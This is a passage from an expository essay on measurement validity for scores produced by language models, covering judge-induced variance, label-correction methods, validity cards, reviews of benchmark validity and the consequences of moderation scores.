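The usual margins of error don't reveal this problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured separately how much uncertainty comes from the choice of items, prompts and models. In a test of whether chatbot replies were safe, the choice of model judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 17%. The choice of prompt accounted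 for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

More data can make the usual margins of error more misleading. Messing ran simulations in which one judge rated chatbot answers using one prompt, and treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the correct answer. The usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct answer only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a single judge's opinion.

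The invented newspaper could have the same problem. Suppose equally reasonable models typically differ by 3 points in their average hostility score. The standard error of 0.45 for 2,000 posts doesn't include this difference, so the uncertainty about the level of hostility stays at about 3 points however many posts the newspaper scores. A comparison between two months is safer, because a constant difference between models cancels out if the same model scores both months.

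### The limits of correction

Studies disagree about how much the corrections help. Baumann and colleagues found that they reduced false positives to about 5%, from 30–38% in uncorrected analyses that included machine labels. But the share of real effects that the analyses missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. Analyses that used 1,000 human labels and no machine labels reached wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which on average was better than any method that used a language model.

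Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues got more favourable results. Using four datasets and four kinds of automatic labels, they checked how close each method's regression estimates came to those from a complete set of expert labels. On average, both corrections came closer than expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. The corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

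The two studies measured different things. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth and still leave it too uncertain to be statistically significant, which Baumann and colleagues would count as a missed effect. A team that wants to know the size of an effect therefore has more reason to use a correction than one that only wants to know whether the effect is significant. Desai and colleagues also note that the gains from such methods tend to be small. Their review found that most validated tasks in social science papers had only one kind of evidence.

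Egami and Shin propose a method for researchers who have no trustworthy human labels. It combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models. If the models' errors are independent, researchers can estimate each model's error rate from the pattern of agreement, since a model whose labels often differ from those of the other two is probably the least accurate. But language models often make the same mistakes, so Egami and Shin allow for shared errors that depend on features researchers can observe, such as a text's length or difficulty. The method would still fail if every model mislabeled irony as hostility and no observed feature captured irony.

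Human labels have a similar weakness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy measurement of an underlying true label. Random mistakes by coders mostly make results less certain or weaker, but systematic mistakes can create false findings. Suppose the coders in the invented example mistake 5% of the harmless posts in Group B for hostile ones because they don't know the group's slang. They will label 24% of its posts hostile, and any correction based on their labels will adjust the group's estimated rate toward 24%. The gap between the groups will then shrink from 8 points to 4 instead of disappearing.

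### Ways of combining the evidence

The oldest way to combine evidence is to write an argument. The author states the intended claim, lists the steps from the scores to that claim, and gives the evidence for each step and the best alternative explanation. For the comparison of two towns, the steps would be that the score is stable, that it rises with hostility, and that nothing else differs between the towns that would raise it. The third step fails, and strong evidence for the first two can't make up for that. A written argument can include almost any kind of evidence, but a skilful writer can also use it to explain away bad results.

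In 2003 the psychologists Drew Westen and Robert Rosenthal proposed a number that is harder to talk around. Researchers predict how strongly a measure should correlate with several other variables, then correlate the predictions with the results. Suppose the invented team had made these predictions for its score:

| Other variable | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coders' hostility ratings | 0.70 | 0.60 |
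| General negativity | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| User reports | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Profanity | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.49. This reflects the team's main problem, which is that negativity and profanity are too closely related to the score.

The number depends heavily on which variables the team includes. Adding enthusiasm for gardening, with a predicted correlation of 0 and an observed one of 0.02, would raise it from 0.49 to 0.85 but teach the team almost nothing about hostility. The number also barely depends on the overall level of the correlations, so subtracting 0.30 from every observed value would leave it almost unchanged. Westen and Rosenthal's second index uses more information, including how closely the other variables are related to each other, but it still depends on good predictions and hard comparisons.

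Li and colleagues recommend a *Validity Card*, a standard report with separate entries for stability, agreement with an independent measure, separation from nuisance factors, differences between known groups, and prediction of outside outcomes. They consider stability and separation from nuisance factors essential. A card makes gaps easy to see, and readers can weigh the entries for their own purpose. The invented team's card would show that dialect results were missing, but only if someone had thought to list dialect as a nuisance factor.

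Li and colleagues also repeat the common rules of thumb that an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75 is "good", one of at least 0.90 is "excellent", and a correlation of at least 0.50 is "large". By these standards the hostility score has good stability and a large correlation with the coders' ratings, yet it is unfit for removing posts. These labels don't account for what the errors are related to or what will happen to the people the errors affect.

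The rating a measure gets from a cut-off can also depend on a technical choice. In Li and colleagues' gratitude example, the intraclass correlation was 0.85 for a single version of the score and 0.98 for the average of all eight, so the same data count as "good" or "excellent" depending on which figure is used. The higher figure applies to the average and would mislead someone who will use only one version.

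### What reviews of published measures found

Li and colleagues graded the 17 papers in their review, which date from 2020 to 2025, on seven kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Papers with none | Papers with partial evidence | Papers with full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Discriminant validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Convergent validity | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Handling of confounding factors | 3 | 14 | 0 |
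| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Face and content validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Definition of the construct | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The papers were strongest on definitions and reliability, and weakest on evidence that could distinguish the construct from something else. Much of the partial evidence came from comparing the measure with related ones, or from steps such as balancing the topics in a dataset without testing whether topic still affected the score.

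The review counted only what the papers reported, so it may have missed checks that researchers did but left out. It also sorted a wide range of practices into only three grades, and the results depend on how strictly "full" is defined. For example, a paper got full marks for handling confounding factors only if it used a formal method for identifying causes. Li and colleagues suggest that future reviews have independent raters grade the papers and report how well the raters agree, but they give no agreement figure for their own review.

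*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger review of benchmarks for language models, in which 29 experts examined 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of the definitions to be contested. About 53% gave some evidence or argument for validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

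Two reviewers independently examined 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Its percentages are therefore approximate, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain why so few papers dealt with uncertainty.

Bean and colleagues also give a graded verdict on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren that developers have used to test the reasoning of language models. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on that kind of problem, but want more justification before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. They think some of the rise in scores over time came from models that had seen the questions during training, since models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems.

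Reviews like these show what researchers reported, not whether the measures work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, while benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

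The benchmarks may define safety differently, so weak agreement between them doesn't prove that any one of them is invalid. But none has enough evidence to serve as the standard for the rest, and a developer can't swap one for another and assume the result means the same thing.

### Consequences as evidence

Using a score can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. Suppose a platform removes posts with the invented score and lets users appeal. Moderators restore 10% of the removed posts written in mainstream English and 40% of those written in African American English. Unless the moderators are treating the two groups differently, the score is probably affected by dialect. Some people never appeal, so the platform should also have readers check a random sample of removed posts.

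Messick would count this harm against the measure, and so would Jacobs and Wallach. They would disagree if the score were accurate. A platform might correctly identify contempt for a governing party's supporters and remove it, and so silence people whom that party had persecuted. Only Jacobs and Wallach would count that silencing against the measure's validity. The difference affects what people call "validity" more than what the platform should do, because someone has to take responsibility for the harm in either case.

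Using a score can also change what it measures. Developers of language models compete for places on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. Messing cites research showing that the company behind one model tested 27 private versions there and published only the best result. The highest of 27 noisy scores will be too high even if all the versions are equally good. On a sample of 4,676 comparisons, Messing estimates the advantage from this selection at 45 rating points with human votes, 56 with a single model judge and prompt, and 32 with an average over three judges and five prompts.

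Evidence that a team collects before launch can go out of date once users learn to evade the score. The platform then has to compare the score with coders' judgments again on new posts, including some that scored low.

### Two objections

Li and colleagues argue that a score can correlate at 0.7 with human labels entirely because of something other than the concept being measured, such as a shared reaction to African American English. This is their reply to the many researchers who would say that current measures work well enough and that there is no need to find out exactly what a score responds to if it agrees with human labels.

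The objection is right about some uses, such as forecasting user reports, and large differences between groups will often survive moderate labelling errors. Baumann and colleagues found that wrong conclusions became less common as effects got larger. But a researcher must decide what a measure is for and which errors would matter before they can know that it works well enough, and that requires some of the work the objection is meant to avoid.

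The other objection is that collecting all this evidence costs too much. Few teams can afford trained coders, several models and an experiment, and also have a natural disaster to study. Researchers may also have good reason to publish an imperfect measure early and let others test it.

The effort put into validation can depend on what is at stake, and some of the most useful checks are cheap. In Messing's safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and repeating every rating eight times would have cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they ask authors to explain the items they skip.

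A team that has run out of money can still make a narrower claim. The hypothetical team could rename its hostility score "negative political tone" and advise against using it to remove posts. Both steps would be free, and the new name would fit the results better.
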